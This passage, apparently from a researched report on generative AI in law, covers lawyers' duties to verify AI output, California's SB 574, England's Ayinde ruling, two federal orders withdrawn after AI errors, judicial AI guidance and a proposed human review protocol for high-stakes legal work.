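| Competence and diligence | Learn what the tool can and can't do, and check its work | Amanda accepts a tool's research without checking the cases |
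| Confidentiality | Find out who can see the inputs and whether the vendor reuses them | Frank types a client's name and plea negotiations into a public chatbot |
| Communication | Consult the client about how the work will be done | Lola never tells a client that an AI tool is drafting documents in his case |
| Candour | Tell the court nothing false, and correct any mistakes | Adam cites two non-existent cases and doesn't correct the motion when challenged |
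| Supervision | Train the people who use the tool and review their work | Anne glances at an associate's AI-assisted motion and files it |
| Honest billing | Charge for the time actually worked | Maria spends two hours on a contract and bills for ten |

The ABA's candour rule forbids only knowingly false statements, so a lawyer who files an invented case believing it is real has probably breached the duty of competence but not the duty of candour. Once the lawyer learns that the case is invented, the same rule requires a correction. In 2023 Colorado disciplined a lawyer named Crabill for filing unchecked citations and for not telling the court after discovering that they were fictitious.

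A lawyer's duty of candour covers evidence as well as law. In Kohls v. Ellison, a 2025 federal case, Minnesota's attorney general told the court that his office had filed an expert's declaration citing academic articles that an AI tool had invented. The court struck the declaration. A lawyer therefore needs to check an expert's references too.

The duties to clients are less clear. In Opinion 512, the ABA says that a lawyer needs the client's informed consent before putting confidential information into a tool that learns from its inputs, and that a standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough. The Washington State Bar Association accepts that a lawyer may not need to discuss a tool built for legal work with the client if the vendor's contract protects confidentiality. Yet in one example it faults a lawyer, Lola, for not getting consent to use a legal tool that her firm had bought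 and tested. It doesn't say what the vendor's contract promised, so a lawyer with a secure legal tool can't tell from the example whether she needs the client's consent.

Maria may charge for the two hours, including the time she spent reviewing the model's work, but not for the time the model saved. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on 31 October, also cover fees. The association has also told lawyers not to bill for learning a new tool, according to Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI*. These rules affect how much checking lawyers do, because a lawyer paid by the hour can charge for it, while a lawyer on a fixed fee loses money the longer it takes.

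A lawyer who signs a paper in a US federal civil case makes a certification under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The lawyer certifies that, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", the legal arguments are supported by existing law or by a serious argument for changing it. The factual claims must also have evidence behind them, or be likely to after further investigation. The test is what a reasonable lawyer would have done, so an honest belief that the cited cases were real is not enough. The lawyer can rely on research done by others, but one who opened none of the cited cases will struggle to show that the inquiry was reasonable, because looking them up takes minutes.

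### California's proposed rules and its new statute

In August 2025 the California Supreme Court directed the State Bar, which regulates the state's lawyers, to consider adding AI duties to the conduct rules. LawNext's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026) quotes the first draft, which required lawyers to "independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment regarding any output" they used in representing a client. Read literally, this would cover even minor output, such as a suggested subject line for an email.

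The drafting committee narrowed this after public comment. The June 2026 version, in the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), would require lawyers to exercise professional judgment whenever they use technology but to verify only the authorities they cite. A separate comment on the candour rule would require them to check, before submitting anything to a court, that each authority exists and is not "fabricated, misstated, or taken out of context". Lawyers would have to read a case to rule out that it was misstated or taken out of context.

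*California's Proposed Ethics Rules Emphasize Duty to Avoid AI Hallucinations*, a post on the law blog Indisputably, argues that the proposed comments only spell out existing duties. That is doubtful for the comment on candour. California's rule, like the ABA's, forbids knowingly false statements, but the comment appears to make skipping the check a breach in itself.

The second round of public comment closed on 6 August 2026. The California Supreme Court would have to adopt any change, and in October Demir still described the candour comment as a proposal.

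California's legislature has imposed a similar duty by statute. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 574 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), forbids lawyers to delegate the practice of law to generative AI and requires them to take reasonable steps to verify its output. It also prohibits court filings from containing any citation that a lawyer responsible for the filing "has not personally verified". The law firm Holland & Knight, quoted in Carolino's *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use* (2026), points out that this applies to every citation, even one that came from a paralegal or an old brief.

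The statute doesn't define "personally verified". A lawyer can confirm in a minute that a case exists but may need much longer to confirm that it supports the argument, and courts will have to decide whether the first check is enough. The citation rule is in the section of California's code that corresponds to federal Rule 11. That section gives a lawyer 21 days to withdraw or correct a challenged paper, even if the judge challenged it. The federal rule gives this grace period only when an opponent asks for sanctions. A California lawyer caught citing an invented case could therefore correct the brief and avoid a sanction under that section, though perhaps not professional discipline.

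California lawyers may soon have different duties from lawyers elsewhere. A New York City Bar Association committee has called for a national framework within the ABA's model rules, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*.

### The English approach in Ayinde

England's High Court recognised a similar duty to verify without a new rule or statute. In June 2025 it decided two cases together, known as Ayinde after the first. In that case, a barrister had cited five non-existent authorities in a homeless man's claim against a London council. In the other, an £89 million claim against Qatar National Bank, 18 of the 45 cited cases did not exist. The client had done the research with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it.

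The court held that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before using them in their work. The same duty applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, so the solicitor could not blame the client. The judges compared this duty to a lawyer's responsibility for the work of a trainee.

The possible penalties are heavier than under Rule 11, ranging from a public reprimand and costs orders to contempt of court and, in the worst cases, referral to the police. The judges found the barrister's conduct serious enough for contempt proceedings but did not start them, partly because the barrister was junior. They referred lawyers in both cases to their regulators. They also said that written guidance alone was not enough, and that in future cases the court would ask what managing partners and heads of chambers (groups of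 barristers who share offices) had done to prevent such errors.

### Who else is responsible?

US conduct rules also make law firm managers responsible for training and supervision. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a Maine federal judge imposed similar duties on a lawyer who had filed unchecked AI citations, ordering her to take a course on generative AI and create "clear procedures" at her firm. This might do more good than a small fine, but only if people follow the procedures. The firm in the Mississippi suit already had a verification policy when its lawyer filed invented cases.

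**Local counsel.** Judges have differed on whether to penalise local counsel for errors in a brief. In Delaware, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over a brief containing AI-invented authorities, but issued $3,000 sanctions against only two of them, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third, the local lawyer, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. The judges in the Mississippi suit and in Couvrette did penalise local counsel.

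Receiving a brief late is a poor excuse for not checking it, because a lawyer who has no time can refuse to file it or ask for an extension. The Delaware lawyer's willingness to take responsibility is a better reason for leniency. Since the outcome seems to depend on the judge, local counsel are safest if they agree in advance on a delivery date that leaves time to open every cited case.

Some courts now criticise lawyers for missing fake cases cited by the other side. The ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* describes several such decisions. In Noland v. Land of the Free, decided in September 2025, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for fabricated citations and quotations. The court found the appeal frivolous but refused to award the other side legal fees because that side's lawyers had not alerted it to the fabrications. Two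 months later, a Minnesota judge called it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked an opponent's citations. The judge did not sanction the lawyer, who had not cited any fake cases himself.

The consequences were worse in a California case in which Joan Pablo Torres Campos sued his former partner for shared custody of a dog. Her lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter, and his lawyer replied without noticing. His lawyer then cited the same cases in a proposed order, which the trial judge adopted. In March 2026 an appeals court agreed that the judge had been wrong to rely on the cases, but held that Torres Campos had lost the right to complain because his own lawyer had put them in the order.

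Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the ABA's ethics committee, told ABA Journal that sanctioning lawyers whose own submissions are accurate is "somewhat of a slippery slope". His objection is stronger in Noland, where the clients had to pay for defending a frivolous appeal after the other side broke the rules, than in the dog case, where the lawyer gave the court a document containing the fake cases. Still, lawyers have always needed to read the cases an opponent relies on in order to answer them. When they do, they will usually discover that a case doesn't exist, so the extra work is mostly checking citations for minor, undisputed points.

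### Should lawyers have to disclose that they used AI?

Some judges require lawyers to say whether they used AI to prepare a filing. Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, issued one of the first such orders in 2023. He told lawyers to certify either that no generative AI had drafted any part of a filing or that a person had checked any AI-drafted text against print reporters or a traditional legal database. In Washington State, a lawyer who ignores a court's disclosure requirement generally also breaches the state's conduct rules.

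SB 574 will require lawyers who use generative AI in any California court case to disclose this "for all documents submitted to the court". California Courts Newsroom's *Use AI?* (2026) described the duty as covering AI used to produce those documents, but the wording could also cover a lawyer who used it only to find cases. The statute doesn't specify how much detail the disclosure must include.

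The existing duties concern whether a filing is accurate, while disclosure concerns how the lawyer produced it. Disclosure can prompt a judge or opponent to look more closely, and having to write it may remind a lawyer to check. But critics doubt that courts need it. Holland & Hart's *Do Lawyers Need an AI Law?*, a commentary on SB 574, notes that lawmakers "are not writing on a blank slate". In a fuller case against disclosure orders, published in *Judicature* in 2023, Grossman, Grimm and Brown argued that Rule 11 and the conduct rules already cover the problem. They also argued that the orders could discourage people from using helpful tools, expose lawyers' confidential working methods and leave them unsure which software they must disclose.

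Disclosure also becomes less informative as more lawyers use AI. If four in five filings carry an AI notice, a judge who checks only those filings does a fifth less work than one who checks them all. A lawyer careless enough to cite cases without opening them may also forget the notice.

Having lawyers certify what they checked would be more useful. Demir reports that Texas has proposed something similar, under which anyone who signs a filing would represent that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. This largely repeats what Rule 11 already implies, but a lawyer is less likely to sign such a specific promise without thinking. It also applies equally to errors from a chatbot and from an old brief, and it doesn't require anyone to decide what counts as AI.

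### How much checking is enough?

It is fairly clear that a lawyer should open every authority cited in a court filing and read the relevant part. How much to check is much less clear when the work is too long to check in full. The ABA says in Opinion 512 that the right amount depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who uses a model to summarise a large set of long contracts need not read them all if the lawyer has already checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set by hand and found them accurate.

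The ABA doesn't say how large the smaller set should be or how many errors are acceptable. Suppose a company is buying a business with 3,000 supplier contracts. If its lawyer checks a random 300 of the model's summaries and finds no errors, the lawyer can be about 95% confident that no more than 1% of the summaries are wrong (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). At 20 minutes each, this takes 100 hours instead of the 1,000 to check them all. But 1% of 3,000 is 30 contracts, and one of them might let a key supplier cancel after the sale. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on the deal, and the client may be better placed than the lawyer to decide.

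The ABA also suggests that good experience with a tool can justify less checking. Lola reduced her checking for the same reason, and the Washington State Bar Association calls this complacency. The two views are compatible if the lawyer keeps testing the tool, because a good record on last year's model or a different kind of contract may not apply to the current work. Neither organization says how often to repeat the test.

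The new rules do little to settle this. Both Rule 11 and the California section containing the new citation rule exclude discovery, the stage when each side hands over documents and much large-scale review takes place. A separate federal rule requires a "reasonable inquiry" in discovery, which raises the same question of how much inquiry is reasonable. Jonathan Morris, a lawyer who commented on California's proposals, raised the need for "proportionate review and verification", according to Gordon Rees Scully Mansukhani's *GRSM Partner Jonathan Morris Submits Supplemental Comments to California State Bar*.

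These duties are even harder to apply to AI agents, which carry out several steps without waiting for a person. The California Supreme Court asked the State Bar to consider agents, but Daily Journal's *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI* notes that the first draft of the rules never used the term. Most of the duties assume that a lawyer sees a draft before it has any effect. If an agent emails a settlement offer to the other side, the client may be bound by it before the lawyer has read it. The lawyer would have to decide beforehand which actions the agent may take without approval, and the proposed rules give little guidance on this.

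## What may a judge hand to a model?

A judge who uses a model has to decide beforehand which parts of the work it may do, just as a lawyer who uses an AI agent does. Judges have few binding rules on this, so what a model may do varies between courtrooms.

### What federal judges use AI for

The 60% figure for US federal judges comes from *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026). In December 2025 the researchers emailed a survey to a random sample of 502 of 1,738 bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges, and 112 replied. Only 22% used any of the twelve listed tools weekly or daily. Westlaw's AI research feature was the most popular (38%), followed by ChatGPT (29%).

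Judges use AI most often to find information. Of the 110 who answered a survey question about tasks, 33 used it for legal research and 17 for reviewing documents. Only two used it to draft case documents such as orders or opinions. Five used it to inform decisions and two to make them, though the survey had no follow-up question about what those two meant.

Asked about tasks, 56 judges said they didn't use AI in their work, but 15 of them had just reported using one of the listed tools, including three who used one weekly. Some may not think of a feature inside Westlaw as AI. Judges also had to answer on behalf of their staff, and several didn't know what their staff used. One judge described a law clerk who, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool for a memo she had already written herself. Ten of the 11 cases cited in the tool's memo were fake.

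A bigger problem is that 390 judges didn't reply. Jaitley and colleagues give a margin of error of about nine percentage points, but that covers only random sampling error. If none of the 390 used AI, the share of the sample using it would be 14%, and if all of them did, it would be 91%. Both extremes are implausible, but the survey can't establish where the share falls between them.

The survey is more useful for showing how unsettled practice is. A third of the judges allowed AI in their chambers (a judge's office and staff), a fifth formally prohibited it and a quarter had no official policy. About 61% said that court administrators had not offered them AI training or that they weren't sure whether it had been offered.

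### Two faulty orders

In the summer of 2025, two federal trial judges withdrew rulings that their staff had prepared with AI.

On 30 June, Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey refused to dismiss a suit by investors against the drug company CorMedix. Three weeks later, CorMedix's lawyers wrote to him about errors in his opinion. Senator Charles Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, listed the errors in a letter demanding an explanation. According to Grassley (2025), the opinion attributed to the defendants two statements that nobody had accused them of making, included quotations that did not appear in the real decisions it cited, and said judges in earlier cases had refused to dismiss suits they had actually dismissed.

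Neals withdrew the opinion the next day. In October, he explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for the research without permission and without telling anyone, and that the opinion was "released in error". A person familiar with the matter had told Reuters that the opinion went out before a review could catch the mistakes. His chambers already banned AI for legal research, according to his letter as quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law blog.

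Neals wrote that the quick withdrawal had avoided any irreparable harm to the parties. But investors suing another company, Outlook Therapeutics, had already cited the faulty opinion to support their case, as Today's General Counsel reported in *Judge Withdraws Opinion After Fabricated Quotes and Legal Errors Are Exposed*. Lawyers elsewhere can cite a false claim in an opinion as law, which they can't do with a false claim in a brief unless a judge accepts it. In August Neals issued a new opinion that reached the same result and didn't mention the old one.

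Henry Wingate in Mississippi issued the second ruling on 20 July 2025, temporarily blocking a state law that restricted diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, the order named plaintiffs and defendants who weren't in the case, misquoted the law and referred to sworn declarations from four people who had nothing to do with the case. The state's lawyers asked for a correction, and Wingate replaced the order three days after issuing it.

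In a letter to the director of the federal courts' administrative office, who forwarded it to Grassley, Wingate (2025) said that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to compile public information from the case file. Drafts in his chambers normally go through several levels of review, including a citation check, but his chambers posted this early draft by mistake before any review.

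Both judges have since changed their procedures. Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft independently, and staff attach a printout of each cited case. The printouts should expose invented cases, but most of the reported errors in the July order concerned people, testimony and the text of a statute. To catch those, the second clerk must compare the draft with the case file. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* reports that Neals put his ban in writing and added levels of review. The extra review will probably do more good than the written ban, since the intern had already ignored an earlier ban.

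Neither judge offers evidence that the usual review would have caught every mistake. People also make such mistakes without AI. A footnote in Grassley's letter to Neals names Wingate as the judge in the CorMedix case, and Wingate's letter twice gives his own 2025 case a case number from 2021.

### Who checks the judge?

When a lawyer files a brief, an opponent who wants to win reads it before the judge acts on it, and judges depend on this. One judge in the survey, who has had between 3,500 and 5,500 cases open at a time, admitted they were unlikely to notice hallucinated cases in a brief unless opposing counsel pointed them out.

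Nobody outside chambers reads a judge's order before it takes effect. In both 2025 cases the losing side found the errors afterward, and they were unusually easy to find because CorMedix knew what it had said and Mississippi's lawyers knew who the opposing parties were. An omission could be much harder to find. If a judge relies on a model's summary of the evidence that leaves out a witness helpful to one side, the parties never see the summary, and the order may give no sign that anything is missing. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Judges and AI*, guidelines for judges from the Sedona Conference, a legal research group, urge particular care where the parties may have no chance to challenge AI-generated information that influences the result.

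A lawyer who spots an error has to raise it with the same judge who will decide the rest of the case. An appeal goes to different judges, but it costs money and takes time. In October 2026, 15 months after Wingate's faulty order, a federal appeals court vacated a separate injunction he issued against the same law and gave the case to another judge, as Robinson (2026) reported in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*.

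Judges also face weaker penalties than lawyers. Lawyers who filed invented cases have paid fines and lost the right to appear in a court for two years. Christina Frohock, a law professor quoted in Law360's *Fed. Judges Unlikely To Face Discipline For Possible AI Use*, said that nobody can compel judges to explain such errors and that judges who stay silent are unlikely to face discipline. Wingate at first declined to explain his order, and both judges gave their full accounts only after Grassley wrote to them.

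Grassley later argued in *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use* that blaming an intern or a clerk "ultimately doesn't matter", because a lawyer could not excuse a bad brief by blaming a paralegal. He is right that the judge is responsible, but letters from a senator are a poor routine check, because they reach only the cases that make the news and judges are supposed to be independent of politicians. Most of the checking therefore has to happen in chambers before the order goes out.

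### Where the rules draw the line

**US federal courts.** A judicial task force on AI sent non-binding interim guidance to all federal judges and staff on 31 July 2025, eleven days after Wingate's order. The courts haven't published it, but the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) summarised it for Grassley. The task force cautions judges against delegating "core judicial functions" to AI, including deciding cases, and recommends extreme caution with novel legal questions. It recommends that users independently verify everything a tool produces and consider whether to disclose its use. It encourages each court to define the tasks for which staff may use approved tools.

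The task force has been slow to make its later work public. By September 2026 its 24 members had identified more than 60 issues and prepared 30 recommendations, with more to come over the following year, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report. Its chair, the appeals judge Sidney Thomas, described uses of AI that are far removed from deciding cases. His court uses it to turn handwritten appeals into readable text, which helps because people without lawyers file 49% of the court's appeals. Three appeals courts also use AI to check whether filings meet formal requirements. If a filing doesn't, a clerk can ask the person to correct and refile it, so the software doesn't reject anyone's appeal.

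Judges in England and Wales have had public guidance on AI since 2023. The latest version, announced in Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), also covers clerks and judicial assistants, the kind of staff who used the tools in both American cases. It discourages judges from using AI for legal analysis, or for research they can't verify independently. American judges use AI most often for research.

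On 9 October 2026 Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, introduced the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Under it, AI is to "support but not replace judicial decision-making". Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that AI may not determine the outcome of a case or displace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or exercise of discretion. Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK and have no access to the web. This protects confidential papers but may make the tools less useful for finding recent law.

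The responsible judge must also have "reviewed, verified and approved" every AI output used in judicial work, according to the passage quoted in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026). Taken literally, this would require a judge who used AI to transcribe a three-day hearing to listen to all three days again. The judiciary has run pilots on transcription, summaries and chronologies, partly to find out how much human checking each task needs. Publishing the pilots' results would help judges more than repeating that they must check everything.

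**California.** Rule 10.430 of the California Rules of Court, adopted in 2025, requires any state court that allows generative AI to have a policy on its use. The policy must forbid putting confidential information into public tools and require reasonable steps to verify output. It covers everything court staff do, but judges only when they are not deciding cases. A separate standard recommends similar precautions to judges who are deciding cases. A court's research attorney must therefore follow the policy when drafting a ruling with AI, even though a judge drafting the same ruling would not have to.

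In March 2026, Los Angeles County's courts announced an AI pilot to help judges write rulings in some cases. Daily Journal's *Beyond chatbots* warns that AI could undermine the principle that judges decide only on the evidence and arguments before them, because a model's learned biases may affect its output in ways that are hard to see.

The European Union's AI Act treats a system as high-risk if its purpose is to help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. That would probably include a tool built to answer questions like Newsom's about the meaning of a word. Purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments, are not high-risk under this rule. The Act also exempts some narrower uses, including a system that only improves work a person has already finished.

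High-risk systems are legal but carry extra duties. Article 14 of the Act requires the developer to design the system so that overseers can interpret and override it. Another article requires the court using the system to choose overseers with the necessary training and authority. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind.

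The Act classifies systems by their intended purpose, so it is easier to apply to tools that companies sell to courts than to a judge who pastes a case into a general chatbot. The Council of Europe, a larger body separate from the EU, has drafted guidelines that avoid this problem by focusing on the court. They guarantee access to a human judge, require courts to be open about using generative AI to draft decisions, and state that the AI's output is never binding.

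### Asking for reasons after choosing the result

All these rules let a judge use a model for research and summaries but not for the decision. Written reasons are harder to classify. Suppose a tenant misses the deadline to appeal against an eviction and asks for more time because of illness. The judge reads the papers, decides the illness was not a good enough excuse, and tells a model to draft a ruling refusing the request. The model then has to supply the reasons for an outcome the judge has already chosen.

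| Rules | What the judge must keep | May the judge use the draft? |
|---|---|---|
| US interim guidance | Core functions, including the decision | Probably, after verifying it |
| England and Wales | The decision, reasoning, assessment of evidence and discretion | Only if the judge had already worked out the reasons |
| California's standard | No specific list of tasks | Probably, after reasonable steps to verify it |
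| EU AI Act | The final decision | Yes, but a tool built for this would be high-risk |

Some courts and judges are stricter. The Supreme Court of Victoria, in Australia, has said it does not use AI to decide cases or prepare reasons, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI*. An American judge in Law360's *Judges On AI* uses AI to review procedure before hearings but doesn't let it evaluate evidence, draft opinions or recommend outcomes.

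The best argument for strictness is that writing reasons can change a judge's mind. Judges sometimes say that an opinion "won't write", meaning that they chose a result and then couldn't justify it. In the tenant's case, a judge who had to explain why the illness was no excuse might reread the doctor's letter and notice that the tenant was in hospital on the day of the deadline. If a model writes a fluent refusal instead, the judge may have no reason to reread the letter.

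American judges have long told law clerks the result they want and asked for a draft. If that is acceptable, it is not clear why judges should be forbidden to do the same with a model. One difference is that a good clerk reads the file and tells the judge if the result looks wrong. A model's draft might also mention the hospital dates, but that is unlikely if the judge asks only for a refusal and perhaps uploads only part of the file.

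The English line is the most sensible of these because it depends on whether the judge has done the reasoning. If the judge can state the main reasons and answer the tenant's best point before opening the draft, the model is only helping with the writing. If the judge learns the reasons from the draft, the model has done part of the judging, as it did for the judges in Pakistan who asked JudgeGPT for the reasoning. The EU's exemption for improving finished work fits this distinction fairly well, since it could cover a tool that polishes a judge's own reasons but not one that supplies them.

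Outsiders can't tell which happened, because the published ruling may look the same either way. A judge can at least make the model's help more useful by asking it to argue against the judge's conclusion. One judge in the survey suggested that AI could "propose alternate legal conclusions after Chambers has arrived at an answer". If the judge asked for the best case for granting the extension, the model would be more likely to mention the hospital.

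### Evidence produced by machines

Judges must also decide how to handle machine output that the parties offer as evidence. Suppose an insurer's software estimates from a video how fast a car was going before a crash. If an expert witness presents the estimate, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the insurer to show that the estimate is more likely than not based on enough data and on a reliable method, reliably applied. If the insurer instead calls an employee who merely ran the program, the insurer may avoid that test.

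A federal advisory committee proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. The rule would apply Rule 702's reliability requirements to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert, with an exception for simple scientific instruments. The committee took public comments from August 2025 to February 2026. It is also considering whether courts need new rules for deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images).

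Supporters of a rule for machine evidence offered without an expert argue that the other side can't cross-examine software, and that a party shouldn't be able to avoid scrutiny by not calling an expert. Opponents think existing rules are enough, since a party must already show that its evidence is what the party says it is. Some also fear that the rule would encourage lawyers to offer more of this evidence. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that the judiciary's efforts have run into concerns about the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and how to define AI. Officials are moving toward shelving the project.

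"Simple instrument" is hard to define. A thermometer clearly qualifies, but lawyers could argue at length about whether a phone's location history comes from one. The objection that the technology changes too quickly is weaker, because a reliability test doesn't depend on which model is current. If the rule were shelved, judges would still have some power to exclude unreliable machine evidence, but they would probably use it less consistently.

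Rule 707 would cover only evidence that the parties offer, not what a judge looks up in chambers. Some judges in the survey reported using AI for "fact research" or general factual questions. Most US states forbid judges to investigate the facts of a case on their own, online or otherwise. A judge who asked a chatbot how fast a car in the case was probably going would violate that ban, but the parties could object only if they found out.

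## How should human review work when the stakes are high?

Most rules tell lawyers and judges to verify a model's output, but few explain how to do it or how to tell whether the checking worked. A review protocol addresses this with a written procedure that sets out who checks which output, what they check it against, and what they record. It matters most when an error could cause someone to lose their liberty, home, child, legal status or a large sum of money, or when the error would be hard to undo.

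### What published proposals ask for

Court bodies tend to start with risk. The AI Policy Consortium for Law & Courts' *Key Considerations for the Use of Generative AI Tools* (2025), written for American courts and lawyers, describes four levels:

- **Minimal risk**, such as summarising a meeting, needs only general supervision.
- **Moderate risk**, such as legal research, needs a person to check the content.
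- **High risk**, such as drafting a judicial opinion, needs close review by a person who makes the final decision.
- **Unacceptable risk** covers automated decisions about matters such as incarceration, family relations and housing, even with a human in the loop.

The top level also includes any use in which a first draft could improperly influence the decision, "even if subconsciously". This criterion is hard to apply. Almost any fluent draft could have that influence, yet the consortium allows models to draft opinions at the level below.

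*AI in Chambers* (Schlegel, 2025) focuses more on the order of work. Schlegel, a Louisiana appeals judge, wrote it as a guide for judges' own offices, not as official policy. In the guide's workflow, the judge first reads the briefs and record, does some legal research and settles on a direction, all without AI. A model then writes a neutral memo with no conclusions and answers questions that test whether it has understood the case. It drafts a ruling only once the judge has taken a position. A person checks the citations and the record at the end, and the office reviews the model's recurring errors every month.

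Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, considers a narrower use, in which judges ask models how ordinary people would see something, such as whether teenagers would take a joke in a Pepsi advertisement as a real offer of a fighter jet. Arbel used eight models to repeat three published experiments on negligence, consent and contracts. The models nearly always reproduced the direction of people's judgments, but they often overstated or understated the size of the effects. Arbel recommends that courts treat such answers as one piece of evidence and disclose the model, the prompt and any type of person the model was told to imitate. Both sides could then challenge these choices, much as they can challenge a court-appointed expert. When the stakes are high, Arbel recommends checking the answers against surveys or focus groups.

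These safeguards are sensible, but one of Arbel's examples fits poorly with the results. In it, a hypothetical judge cites a model's estimate that 68% of teenagers would see the advertisement as an offer. The judge discounts the figure because of contract law, but the experiments give no reason to trust such an exact figure in the first place.

Williams is sceptical of protocols in general, and argues that legal institutions require training, checklists and sign-offs because they don't know how often AI tools fail. The Mississippi firm whose lawyer filed invented cases had a policy requiring verification, but it didn't specify how much checking that tool and task needed. Williams wants researchers to publish failure rates for each task and tool, and to repeat the tests when the tool or the law changes.

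That criticism is fair, but a lawyer with a deadline next week can't wait for the research. Some checks also work regardless of the failure rate. Looking up a cited case shows whether it exists, even if nobody knows how often the tool invents cases.

### Eight steps and the support for them

The table combines these proposals into one protocol. The evidence concerns single steps, and much of it comes from outside law.

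| Step | What it should catch | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sort the task | Use of a model where nobody could find or undo a mistake | Reasoning |
| 2. State what the model may not do | A summary that turns into a decision | One bail study, otherwise reasoning |
| 3. Record a first view before seeing the output | Anchoring on the model's answer | Several experiments, with mixed results |
| 4. Verify each authority | Invented, misquoted, misused or outdated law | Good evidence from court cases and tests |
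| 5. Search for what the model left out | Missing cases, facts and arguments | Reasoning |
| 6. Keep a log and disclose | Errors that only the other side could recognise | Reasoning |
| 7. Have a second person check a sample | Errors the first reviewer tends to miss | One large study, with discouraging results |
| 8. Report errors and stop if they recur | A tool that has become unreliable | Reasoning |

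### Before anyone opens the output

To classify a task, a reviewer needs to ask how much harm an error would cause, how easy the output is to check, whether a mistake could be undone, and how much discretion the task involves. The AI Policy Consortium for Law & Courts partly merges these questions. For example, it rates legal research as a moderate risk, but research for a murder appeal could affect whether someone spends life in prison.

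The stakes depend mostly on the case, while the discretion required and how easily a lawyer can check the work depend on the task. A chronology for an asylum hearing is high-stakes, but a model could reasonably prepare it because it takes little discretion and a lawyer can check every date against the file. Deciding whether the client's account is believable is just as high-stakes, and there is no document to check the answer against.

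Williams lists five options for a lawyer when checking a model's output would be expensive. The lawyer can decline the task, do it without the tool, use the tool only for parts it does reliably and someone can check, check everything anyway, or check some of it and accept the remaining risk. The last option is hard to justify in a high-stakes matter because the client bears most of that risk. Splitting the task is often the most practical option. For example, a model can extract dates from a medical file while the lawyer decides what they mean for the claim.

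The second step is to write down what the model may not do before anyone prompts it. In July 2025, the Kerala High Court in India issued a policy for its district courts that bans using AI to produce any finding, relief, order or judgment. Schlegel would not rely on a model to resolve ambiguous legal standards or interpret controlling precedent. New York's courts consider general-purpose AI tools unsuitable for legal research and writing. Williams adds that when those courts approve a tool, they mean only that the technology is safe to use, not that it suits any particular task.

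High-stakes cases call for a separate ban on recommendations. Albright studied bail decisions in a place where judges received the same risk predictions throughout, but the use of recommendations changed. Recommending lenient bail increased its use by 50%, partly because the recommendations shielded judges from blame if a decision turned out badly. These recommendations came from risk tools, but a language model that advises detention could shield a judge in the same way.

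The third step, recording a first view, has more direct evidence. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked members of the public in Spain to judge defendants' guilt from witness testimony, with advice from a supposed AI system. In the first of two experiments, 150 people judged three cases each, and the advice was always wrong. About half saw the advice before giving their own judgment, and the rest saw it afterward. Those who saw it first judged less accurately.

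Real systems often show the advice first. Agudo and colleagues cite RisCanvi, a tool that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials disagree with it 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend.

An experiment that gives people only wrong advice can't measure what they lose by resisting good advice. Results from medicine are less favourable to having reviewers form their own view first. In *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians scored 85% on diagnosis when a language model gave its opinion before they gave theirs and 82% when it gave its opinion afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance. Clinicians without AI scored 75%. *Who Goes First?* (2022) tested 19 veterinary radiologists and found that those who committed to a view first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right.

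Forming a view before seeing the AI's output does not remove the AI's influence either. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists' final estimates were, on average, about halfway between their own initial estimates and the AI's. The AI's influence was stronger under time pressure.

Recording a first view therefore seems to protect people from bad advice, but they may lose some of the benefit of good advice. That tradeoff is reasonable when bad advice could put someone in jail, but less clearly so for a routine contract. Reviewers can also become too attached to their first view. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite experiments in which judges showed confirmation bias. Reviewers can reduce this risk by also writing down what would change their minds.

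### Checking what is there and what is missing

In the fourth step, the reviewer verifies each authority outside the tool and records the result. Schlegel suggests having a model look for errors before a person does the final check. This can help if the model has been given the sources. Without them, asking it to confirm quotations repeats the mistake Mata's lawyer made with ChatGPT.

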